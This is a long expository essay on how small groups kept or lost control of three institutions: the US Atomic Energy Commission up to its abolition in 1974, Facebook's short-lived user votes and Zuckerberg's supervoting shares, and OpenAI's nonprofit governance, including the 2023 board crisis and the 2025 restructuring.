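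Strict rules would have been hard to write in any case, because nobody yet knew how steel and other materials would behave after years of radiation. The AEC judged each plant separately and licensed it in two steps. A company could start building once it had given "reasonable assurance" of safety, and could settle the remaining questions before it began to operate. By then it had spent most of the money for the plant, so being refused an operating license would have been very expensive.

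In 1956 a group led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that produces more fuel than it uses, on the shore of Lake Erie. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts doubted that enough was known to show the reactor would be safe. The commission approved construction anyway and at first kept the panel's report from the public. Members of the joint committee were furious, and in 1957 Congress required the AEC to publish such reports and hold public hearings. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, although little radiation escaped.

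Another obstacle was that insurers would cover no more than $60 million per reactor. In March 1957, a Brookhaven National Laboratory study for the AEC estimated that the worst accident, which it described as extremely unlikely, might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. The Price-Anderson Act, passed that September, added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability at $560 million, about 8 per cent of Brookhaven's highest damage estimate. The act assured victims of some compensation when the company responsible might otherwise have gone bankrupt. But the cap also spared the companies building reactors from paying for the full risk, and it gave the AEC a reason to avoid alarming accident estimates whenever the act came up for renewal.

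### How the commission treated its critics

Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired the AEC's scientific advisory committee until 1952. In 1949 the committee advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, also opposed the programme. His dispute with Strauss over it was the last of several, most of them about secrecy, according to Power Magazine. In January 1950 Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

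In November 1953 William Borden, until recently the joint committee's staff director, told the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The AEC suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, and a three-man board heard the case in the spring of 1954. The commission's lawyer used classified files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see, and the FBI gave Strauss reports of their private conversations with Oppenheimer. The board found him loyal but recommended, two to one, against restoring his clearance. The commissioners agreed, four to one, a day before the clearance would have expired.

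Oppenheimer had admitted lying to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union, so his accusers had some grounds for concern. But the AEC had cleared him in 1947, when it already knew most of the evidence. The main new factors since then were his advice on the hydrogen bomb and the enemies it had made him. In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision because the AEC had broken its own rules, but she did not rule on whether he should have kept his clearance.

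The AEC withheld an unwelcome study of reactor accidents until 1973. In 1964 it had asked Brookhaven to update the 1957 accident estimates before Congress renewed the liability cap. Reactors had become much larger, and the new calculations suggested as many as 45,000 deaths in the worst case. In 1965 the commission told the joint committee in a letter that the damage could be substantially greater than in the earlier study, but it published no new report. Congress extended the cap for ten years. The AEC released the working papers only after critics threatened to sue for them. It could fairly object that the calculations assumed nearly every safeguard would fail and did not show how likely that was, but it had published the 1957 study, which had the same weakness.

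John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin studied the health effects of radiation at the Livermore laboratory in California, which the AEC paid for. In 1969 they calculated that if every American received the maximum average dose that federal guidelines allowed, about 17,000 more people would develop cancer each year. They wanted the limit cut to a tenth of its level. The AEC replied, correctly, that power stations released far less radiation than the guidelines allowed, but it didn't explain why the limit needed to be so high. Livermore then took away most of Tamplin's staff. He and Gofman called this retaliation, which the laboratory denied.

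In 1972 a National Academy of Sciences committee put the likely toll at about 6,000 deaths a year, well below the 32,000 that Gofman and Tamplin had since estimated, but agreed that the limit was higher than necessary. The AEC had already proposed much stricter rules for emissions from power stations. Oppenheimer could no longer work on nuclear weapons without a clearance. But Gofman and Tamplin's evidence was medical and mostly public, so they could take it to newspapers and to a Senate subcommittee on pollution that the joint committee did not control.

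### "Too cheap to meter"

Strauss told a meeting of science writers in September 1954 that their children could expect electricity "too cheap to meter" at home. Critics have treated this as the nuclear industry's great broken promise. The industry's defenders, including a trade association in a 1980 article, have replied that Strauss was thinking of fusion, which releases energy by joining light atoms. The AEC had a secret fusion project at the time, which he could not mention.

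The historian Thomas Wellock examined the dispute in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*. He found nothing in Strauss's papers suggesting the speech was about fusion, and the notes Strauss's staff prepared dealt with ordinary reactors, which split uranium atoms. A few days later, when radio interviewers asked about commercial power from such reactors, Strauss repeated the prediction and said he hoped to live to see it come true. He was much more cautious when he revealed the fusion project in 1955. Wellock's evidence is convincing, but he also notes that Strauss told his audience he was speaking only for himself. Electricity companies disliked the phrase "too cheap to meter", and one company president called it a myth because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill.

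A fairer test of the AEC is its official aim of making nuclear power competitive with other sources. Utilities ordered about fifty reactors in 1966 and 1967, before any large plant had operated long enough for its real costs to be known. The federal Energy Information Administration later found that 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 had cost, on average, about three times their original estimates. Annual orders peaked at around forty in 1973. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and after 1978 they ordered no more for decades. The AEC had forecast about a thousand reactors by 2000, but the country had just over a hundred.

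The AEC was not responsible for all of this. Demand for electricity grew much more slowly after 1973, and high interest rates made slow construction very expensive. The reactors that utilities finished came to supply about a fifth of the country's electricity, and no accident at a licensed plant is known to have killed a member of the public. The AEC protected uranium miners, many of them Navajo, least well. It was the main buyer of their ore but said it had no authority over conditions in the mines, even as evidence grew that the air in them caused lung cancer.

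### The loss of control, 1971–1974

The licensing chapter of the new Atomic Energy Act (U.S. Congress, 1954) had given the AEC's opponents a way to fight it by providing for hearings and judicial review. These provisions became much more useful in 1970, when another law required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC told its licensing boards that they could ignore environmental questions unless somebody raised them at a hearing.

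Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, challenged these rules. In July 1971 the D.C. Circuit appeals court found that the AEC had made "a mockery" of the environmental law. The commission had to review the environmental effects of dozens of plants, which held up licences for well over a year. James Schlesinger, who became chairman that August, decided not to appeal. He told companies in the industry that the AEC would no longer fight the industry's political battles.

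The next dispute was about emergency core cooling systems, the pumps and pipes that should flood a reactor with water if it loses its normal supply. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission traces doubts about these systems to work on a test reactor in Idaho. In small-scale experiments there in 1970, almost none of the emergency water reached the simulated core. The AEC issued temporary rules and, in January 1972, opened national hearings to avoid arguing the question again at every plant.

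The hearings lasted until mid-1973 and filled more than 22,000 pages. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a Massachusetts group, questioned the AEC's witnesses in detail. Some of the commission's own safety researchers admitted under oath that they doubted the rules, and the hearings also revealed that their superiors had discouraged them from saying so. This showed that the public could not rely on the AEC to report its own experts' doubts. The AEC tightened the rules slightly. Larger tests after 1978 suggested that the cooling systems worked better than critics had feared, but by then the AEC no longer existed.

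The commission's alliance with the joint committee was also weakening. In 1973 its new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, reorganised her staff without the committee's consent, which some members resented and others admired. The Congressional Research Service reports that some members had come to doubt nuclear power, and that other committees were claiming jurisdiction over parts of the subject. On 8 October 1974 the House gave its Interior Committee responsibility for reviewing civilian nuclear energy.

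Three days later, President Gerald Ford signed the law that abolished the AEC. It gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and weapons to an Energy Research and Development Administration. Critics wanted to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. The White House wanted a single agency for energy research after the oil embargo of 1973, and much of the industry hoped that an independent regulator would restore public trust and speed up licensing. Chet Holifield, a long-serving leader of the joint committee and a champion of nuclear power, managed the bill in the House. Support from both critics and advocates of nuclear power makes abolition look less like a victory for the AEC's opponents than a reorganisation its supporters could also accept.

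The joint committee lasted a little longer. The House took away its power over legislation in January 1977, and the U.S. Congress (1977) abolished it by a law approved that September.

### Publicity, committees and cost

*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, gives the best-known explanation of the AEC's fall. It describes the AEC, the joint committee and the industry as a policy monopoly, a small set of institutions that keep others out of a subject with the help of a widely accepted idea. In this case, the idea was that nuclear power meant progress. If the idea loses its appeal, other politicians have a reason to get involved. They hold hearings, which attract more criticism, and the monopoly can collapse quickly after decades of stability.

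Baumgartner's *Agendas and Instability proposal* describes a study of eight issues, including nuclear power. The study drew on an index of popular magazines, the *New York Times* and records of congressional hearings. It classified the magazine articles by tone and counted the committees that held hearings. Favourable articles greatly outnumbered critical ones in the 1950s, but by the end of the 1960s most were critical. The joint committee held most of the early hearings, but in the 1970s many committees held them, and the hearings became more critical. The press therefore turned against nuclear power about a decade before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which people often blame for the industry's decline.

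The order of events fits Baumgartner and Jones's theory but does not prove that bad publicity caused the collapse. Reactors grew much larger in the late 1960s, and engineers became more worried about accidents. These changes alone could have led to both the critical articles and the hearings. Utilities still ordered a record number of reactors in 1973, after several years of mostly critical coverage. Rising costs and falling demand contributed greatly to the later cancellations. Baumgartner and Jones could answer that hearings and lawsuits added to those costs, but it is difficult to say by how much.

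Magazine coverage is also a poor guide to public opinion. A Harris poll in 1975 found that 63 per cent of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants and 19 per cent opposed it. The AEC had lost control while most people still approved of the technology it promoted. In their 1983 article *Nuclear Power*, Cohen and Lichter put more of the blame on the media and activists, and noted that most scientific experts still supported nuclear energy. Baumgartner and Jones's account holds up best on committees and courts. A fairly small number of opponents could defeat the AEC once they could take their case to people outside the small group that had controlled nuclear policy.

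### What outlasted the commission

The military half of the programme changed far less than the civilian half.

| Area | In 1947 | Since the late 1970s |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads | The AEC designed and built them for the government | The Department of Energy does so |
| Weapons secrets | The AEC decided what people could publish | The Department of Energy decides, in some cases with the Defense Department |
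| Reactor fuel | The AEC owned it all | Companies can own it, as they have since 1964 |
| Power stations | No private company could own a reactor | Companies own most of them, under licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Oversight in Congress | One joint committee | Several committees in each house |

The 1954 act behind these arrangements also survived and, with later amendments, is still the basis of nuclear regulation, according to the National Academies' *The McMahon Act*. Information about nuclear weapons is still secret unless officials release it. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author said he had used only public sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar material.

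Civilian nuclear power depended on private investors and public licences, so opponents could get a hearing, sue and cause expensive delays. Weapons production needed neither investors nor licences, and its managers had a single customer, spent public money and could withhold evidence from outsiders.

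## Facebook's user votes and its founder's control since 2009

Mark Zuckerberg started Facebook as a Harvard student in 2004, and by 2009 about 200 million people were using the site to share news and photographs with friends. Facebook's mandate came from this mass use, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission's came from Congress, which eventually withdrew it. Unhappy Facebook users could only complain or leave until 2009, when the company also offered them a vote. It ended the voting system in 2012. By then Zuckerberg controlled a majority of the shareholders' votes, and he still does at the company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021.

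### A promise made under protest

Facebook's terms had allowed it to use people's posts and photographs until they deleted them or closed their accounts. In February 2009 the company removed the sentence that set this limit. Ozer (2009) explained in *Facebook's Latest About-Face* that the change suggested Facebook could keep using the material for ever. A protest group on the site attracted 150,000 members, according to *88% of Facebook Users Oppose Changes to Privacy Policy and Voting Rights* (2012) by the privacy organisation EPIC. Facebook then restored the old terms.

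On 26 February, Facebook (2009) announced that users would vote on its new governing documents, and that the result would bind the company if more than 30 per cent of active registered users took part. Later changes would also go to a vote if they attracted enough comments, a threshold the draft rules set at 7,000. The company kept control of decisions about its products.

A month later, before anyone had voted, five Cambridge computer scientists called the plan "democracy theatre". In *Comments on Facebook's Proposed Governance Scheme*, Bonneau, Preibusch and colleagues (2009) pointed out that Facebook would write the options, publicise the ballot and decide who counted as an active user. They thought the threshold was probably unrealistic and that only the threat of users leaving really influenced the company.

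### Three votes

| Vote | Votes cast | Active users | Turnout | 30% threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | over 600,000 | about 200 million | 0.3% | 60 million | 74% for the new rules |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | over 900 million | 0.04% | 270 million | 87% against the new rules |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | about 1.01 billion | 0.07% | 303 million | 88% against the new rules |

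Facebook adopted its own proposal each time. In 2009, when users agreed with the company, it announced that it would ignore the threshold and treat the result as valid (Los Angeles Times, *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did*, 2009). Its general counsel said it would consider a lower threshold for later votes (Ortutay, *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall*, 2009). In 2012, when users disagreed with the company, Facebook applied the threshold, which was still 30 per cent.

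The last vote was on a package that would abolish voting, let Facebook combine its data with Instagram's and change the controls on who could send people messages. Users had to accept or reject all of it, so some of the 88 per cent who rejected it may not have been defending the right to vote. Elliot Schrage, then Facebook's head of communications and policy, gives the audited result in *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012) as 589,141 votes for the existing rules and 79,731 for the new ones. Sources disagree slightly about the number of active users. Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, in *A Democracy called Facebook?*, use 1.06 billion, which would raise the threshold to 318 million.

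### How the turnout rule worked

Under a turnout rule, people who don't vote can decide the result. Suppose 20 per cent of users vote against a change and 9 per cent vote for it. Turnout is 29 per cent, short of the required 30, so the vote does not count and the change goes ahead. If 16 per cent vote against and 15 per cent vote for, turnout is 31 per cent and the opponents win with fewer votes than before, because more supporters took part. Supporters of Facebook's proposals therefore had good reason not to vote.

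Facebook's rule also favoured the company when a vote failed, because the company could then replace the existing rules. In Italy, by contrast, a referendum to repeal a law fails unless more than half the electorate votes, and the existing law stays in force.

Facebook's growth made the threshold much harder to reach. Thirty per cent of users was 60 million people in 2009 and about 303 million by the end of 2012. The number of comments needed to trigger a vote stayed at 7,000, so it became easier to call one, as eWeek's *Facebook to End User Voting on Privacy Policies* pointed out.

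Poor publicity partly explains the low turnout. In June 2012 Facebook notified only the two million or so people who followed its governance page, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Your voice your vote*. In December it emailed more than a billion users, but the number of votes only doubled. Engelmann and colleagues found complaints that notices had gone into spam folders. They also mention an experiment on 61 million Facebook users during the 2010 congressional elections, in which showing people that their friends had voted produced about 340,000 extra votes. Facebook did not try this in its own votes, but a similar effect would still have left the December vote some 300 million short of the threshold.

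Some minimum turnout was reasonable, because a self-selected 0.07 per cent of users should not decide for a billion others. But Facebook could have lowered the threshold, or asked a random sample of several thousand users and accepted their answer.

The company gave other reasons for ending the votes. In *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* (Schrage, 2012), it said the 7,000-comment trigger encouraged quantity over quality. That was partly fair, since many comments in Engelmann and colleagues' sample were copied text, some of it based on mistaken ideas about copyright. Facebook also argued that it had grown to a billion users and now answered to regulators and the stock market. *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012) had already listed oversight by Ireland's data protection commissioner and privacy audits under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the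 American consumer and competition regulator.

Regulators can punish a company that breaks the law, but users might object to changes that are legal. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated the FTC settlement, and Zuckerberg remained in charge.

### Ten votes a share

Facebook created two classes of shares in November 2009, seven months after the first user vote. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten votes each and are known as supervoting shares because they have far more votes than their economic value would justify. They let their holders control a company they mostly do not own.

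Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists about 2,196 million Class A and 342 million Class B shares in April 2026. Class B makes up 13.5 per cent of the shares but has 61 per cent of the votes (3,424 million of 5,620 million). Zuckerberg owns nearly all the Class B shares, according to *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal on the website of PRI, an investor network.

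Zuckerberg could keep control with an even smaller stake. If one person owns all the Class B shares and they make up a fraction *x* of the company, that person has a majority of the votes when 10*x* is greater than 1 − *x*, or when *x* is above one-eleventh (9.1 per cent). Class B shares generally become Class A shares when sold, so Zuckerberg could sell almost a third of his stake and still outvote everyone else combined.

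In 2026 the pension plan of NorthStar Asset Management, an investment firm, asked Meta's board to move to one vote per share, preferably within seven years. The board replied in Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) that the current structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term. Shareholders voted on 27 May. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records about 1.31 billion votes for the proposal and 3.65 billion against, or 26.5 per cent support.

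The governance blogger corpgov calculated in *Meta AGM Results* that support for the proposal rises to 85 per cent without Zuckerberg's 3.42 billion votes. This assumes that he cast them all against it, which is very likely. Even if every other shareholder had supported the proposal, it would have received only about 39 per cent. A proposal to publish results by share class, which the investor coalition ICCR (2026) had defended as a way to see what ordinary shareholders think, also failed.

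Zuckerberg can also choose the whole board, so Meta's directors cannot threaten him as generals threaten a dictator in Milan Svolik's account. The courts have restrained him more effectively than the board has. In 2016 Facebook planned to issue non-voting shares so that he could give away most of his wealth without losing control. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in 2017, just before the trial.

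Ordinary shareholders have had some influence on Zuckerberg by selling their shares. Meta's share price fell by almost two-thirds in 2022, partly because investors disliked its heavy spending on virtual reality. That November Zuckerberg cut 11,000 jobs and promised a "year of efficiency" for 2023. Falling advertising income also pushed him to cut costs, but investors' selling had probably influenced him more than any of their votes.

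### Buying competitors and limiting their access

Facebook agreed to buy the photo-sharing app Instagram for $1 billion in April 2012, and bought the messaging service WhatsApp for about $19 billion in 2014. Verdict's *US FTC pursues appeal in failed case against Meta's acquisitions* notes that regulators did not oppose either purchase at the time. Zuckerberg had written in a 2008 email that "it is better to buy than compete", and the FTC later used the email against the company.

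Facebook made it harder for competitors to reach its users. It let outside apps use its data, for example to show people which of their friends had already joined, but its rules banned apps that copied its main features. In January 2013 Twitter launched Vine, an app for very short videos, and Facebook stopped Vine's users from finding their Facebook friends in the app. Facebook dropped the rule in 2018. A century earlier, the Bell company had similarly refused to connect its telephones with those of large local competitors.

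### The antitrust case

In December 2020 the FTC sued to make Facebook sell Instagram and WhatsApp. It also challenged the restrictions on app developers, but Judge James Boasberg removed that part of the case in 2022 because Facebook had already abandoned the policy. The claim about the two purchases went to trial in 2025, and Boasberg ruled for Meta that November.

His decision depended on which companies competed with Meta. The FTC had defined the market as services for keeping up with friends and family, which left out TikTok and YouTube. Gulf News' *Monopoly case* reports the judge's finding that Facebook and Instagram now mainly show short videos that their software recommends, almost identical in form to TikTok's. Content from friends accounted for only 17 per cent of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7 per cent of their time on Instagram. Boasberg also relied on evidence that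 people turn to TikTok and YouTube when they cannot use Meta's apps. He concluded that Meta had no monopoly in a market that included those two.

The FTC appealed in January 2026. One of its officials said that Boasberg should have considered a longer period, not just Meta's position at the time of the trial. The objection is historically fair, because TikTok did not exist when Facebook bought Instagram and WhatsApp, and the ruling does not settle whether Facebook was a monopoly then. But the FTC wanted to break up Meta, which is harder to justify if the company already has strong competitors.

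Meta told the appeals court in August that friends' posts make up less than 15 per cent of Facebook's feed and 5 per cent of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because Meta's own software selects what appears in the feeds. In early October the FTC was still asking the court to reinstate the case (MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

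### The Oversight Board

In 2018 Zuckerberg proposed an independent body to review the company's decisions about what people may post. That body, the Oversight Board, began taking cases in 2020. Its members include lawyers, journalists and former politicians, and Meta funds it through a trust. Meta must follow the board's rulings on whether a post stays up, unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, which the company must answer but need not adopt.

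Users sent Meta's Oversight Board more than a million appeals in 2022, and it published about a dozen full decisions, so almost nobody who appeals gets a ruling. The board's influence extends beyond those decisions because it chooses cases that raise wider questions and Meta has adopted many of its recommendations.

The Oversight Board has no power over Meta's data collection, acquisitions or choice of chief executive, and it cannot stop Meta from changing its rules. In January 2025 Meta announced it would end its American fact-checking programme and relax its rules on hateful speech. The board could only object afterwards, and in April it said Meta had acted "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". NorthStar quoted this criticism in its case for equal voting rights.

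The Oversight Board has restrained the company more than the user votes did. It has reversed many of Meta's decisions about individual posts, whereas the votes never stopped any of Facebook's proposals. The votes were stronger in theory, because they could have blocked a change to the rules themselves.

### Why users stayed

The blog post *Democracy theater* (2012) argued that people who hated Facebook's policies would find it easier to stop using the site than to vote. Closing an account was easy, but anyone who left lost touch with friends who stayed. Like Bell's telephone network, Facebook became more useful as more people joined, which economists call a network effect. Facebook strengthened this effect by keeping its network separate. Bonneau and colleagues noted in 2009 that the company had refused to join OpenSocial, a project that let several other networks work together, and had fought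 services that showed people several networks on one page.

The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and three colleagues measured the problem in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). They asked American students how much they would want to be paid to give up Instagram for four weeks. On average, the students wanted $47 if everyone else stayed on it, but they would have paid $10 for everyone at their university, themselves included, to give it up. Many were apparently using Instagram partly because others were. Students are not typical users, and a month is a short time, but the result shows why continued use can be a poor measure of approval.

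Network effects did not make Facebook's position permanent. Facebook had itself overtaken an earlier network, MySpace. Google spent heavily on Google+, a direct imitation of Facebook, but closed it to the public in 2019. TikTok succeeded with a different product, which recommends videos by strangers, so new users can enjoy it even if none of their friends use it. TikTok could also reach people through their phones without Facebook's help, whereas MCI had needed AT&T's local lines to reach telephone customers.

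Network effects therefore explain Facebook's first decade better than its second. Meta's apps still had 3.58 billion daily users in December 2025, but many of them also use TikTok or YouTube, and Meta has had to copy its competitors to keep their attention. Zuckerberg's control depends much less on users. He has 61 per cent of the shareholder votes, and would keep them even if half the users left and Meta became worth far less.

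## OpenAI and its nonprofit promise since 2015

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders included Sam Altman, now its chief executive, Greg Brockman, its president, the researcher Ilya Sutskever, and Elon Musk, who left the board in 2018. The small group in control is OpenAI's senior executives and directors. Their support came first from donors, researchers and a public that trusted a laboratory nobody owned, and later from ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. Altman lacked the protection from his board that Mark Zuckerberg's shares give him at Meta. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he had his job back within five days.

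### What OpenAI promised, 2015–2019

The founders announced in 2015 that OpenAI would develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They encouraged its researchers to publish their work and offered to share any patents with the world. Musk, Altman and other backers pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI later reported receiving about $135 million in donations, including less than $45 million from Musk.

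OpenAI was a Delaware nonprofit corporation with no owners, and its directors chose their own successors. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". A promise to benefit everyone is hard to enforce because few people have the right to sue over it.

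In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, which made the promise more specific. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that would harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". Because it worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety, it also promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI left the details to later agreements and named nobody else to judge whether a rival qualified.

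Training large models soon cost more than donors would give. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money but was controlled by the nonprofit's board. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get everything above that cap. If a $10 million investment earned $3 billion, for example, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit $2 billion. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission.

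Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. Its licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had built it. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's later conversion, describes the nonprofit's power in this period as management-level control. The board could overrule or dismiss any executive, and its legal duty was to the mission.

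### Five days in November 2023

By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner came from outside. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft learned of the dismissal minutes before the public did.

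Executives and investors spent the weekend pressing the directors to bring Altman back. Late on Sunday the directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, an outsider, as interim chief executive. Hours later Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, announced that he would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured all of them of jobs. Sutskever also signed, and publicly said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

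On the night of 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a software executive, became chairman. As concessions to the old directors, Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back immediately, and a law firm would investigate what had happened. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Altman rejoined the board that month.

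### Why the board lost

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not make other people work without him. OpenAI depended on the researchers and engineers who knew how to build its models, and on Microsoft, which provided money and computers. Both preferred Altman to the board. Iran's President Bani-Sadr was in a similar position in 1981. He had a strong formal claim to office but no organisation that would act on it.

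Microsoft's offer mattered because it removed the usual risk of defecting. In the model that Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues developed, supporters stay loyal because a challenger may have no place for them. Microsoft promised everyone a job, and it had rights to much of OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have resumed their work there, although the move would have been slow and expensive. Many of those who signed may not have wanted to go, but the directors could not safely assume that 700 people were bluffing.

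Employees also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. No one can say how many signed out of loyalty to Altman, how many for the money, and how many because everyone around them was signing.

The directors also handled the dismissal badly. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety procedures, and that she and her colleagues had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Taylor replied by citing the law firm's finding that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct, and that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. If the directors had published such evidence on the first day, fewer people might have signed the letter.

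Toner and McCauley concluded in *The Economist* in May 2024 that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". One mismanaged dismissal is weak evidence for such a general claim. But the dismissal does show that the board's power depended on people who had no formal role in the 2019 structure and could withdraw their cooperation in a weekend.

### The safety team and the exit agreements

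In July 2023, four months before the dismissal, OpenAI created a team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. It promised this work 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that share, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Sutskever and Leike left that month, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

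Altman restated the pledge in August 2024 as at least 20 per cent of computing resources for safety work across the whole company. Since OpenAI now has far more computing power than in 2023, this could mean a larger amount than the original promise. The new version is also easier to meet, because the company decides what counts as safety work. Outsiders cannot check either version without a breakdown of how OpenAI uses its computers. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that new monitoring added about 20 per cent to OpenAI's computing needs. That figure measures the computing used to watch its models, so it does not show that OpenAI kept the 2023 pledge.

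In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about this provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and Altman's signature. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them. Until then, the terms had discouraged the people who knew most about OpenAI from telling the public what they knew.

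### The restructuring of 2025

Altman's return left the nonprofit's legal powers in place, and investors wanted to limit them. Those who invested in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. That December, OpenAI proposed that its business be run by a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would keep a minority stake and fund charitable work in health care, education and science.

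Reports in January 2025 put that stake at about $30 billion. In February a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The board rejected the offer, but the bid made $30 billion much harder to defend as a fair price.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities and could have sued to stop OpenAI's restructuring plan. Delaware's attorney general opened a review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. In May 2025, after pressure from both offices, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep control. The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025, when the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general obtained 20 concessions in return for not objecting.

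| | 2019–2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| What the nonprofit controls | The whole business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Appointment of directors, and approval of safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus everything above the profit cap | About $30 billion, as reported | 26% (about $130 billion), plus a warrant |
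| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No special right |

Not For Private Gain considered the outcome much better than the original plan but weaker than the structure it replaced.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It can require extra precautions or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk rules would allow the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors.

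Some of these terms are weaker than they look. Other shareholders can also dismiss company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The company's board decides which of its members count as independent. The Foundation's rights depend on a special class of shares, which its board may give up. California would get 21 days' notice of a change of control. Almost all the Foundation's directors, who would have to defend the nonprofit's power, also sit on the company board that it is supposed to restrain. Anthropic, by contrast, gave a separate trust the right to choose some of its directors.

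### What the profit cap would have paid

The restructuring abolished the profit cap. Suppose investors and employees together could have received at most *C* under the old rules, and OpenAI's profits eventually come to *V*. Leaving aside its small ordinary stake, the nonprofit would have received any profits above *C*, or *V* − *C*. A 26 per cent stake gives it 0.26*V*. The nonprofit would have received more under the old rules if *V* − *C* is greater than 0.26*V*, or when *V* is more than about 1.35 times *C*.

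If *C* were $1 trillion and OpenAI produced $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $200 billion under the cap and would now receive $312 billion. If OpenAI produced $5 trillion, it would have received $4 trillion under the cap and would now receive $1.3 trillion. The Foundation gets more than before if OpenAI's returns are ordinary, but it gave up most of the money it would have received from extreme returns, which were the reason for having a cap.

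The real *C* is unknown because OpenAI has not published the details. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, doubling about every four years, so the old promise was already getting weaker. The Foundation also holds a warrant that gives it more shares if their price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards haste by the Foundation, whose board also decides when to delay a model.

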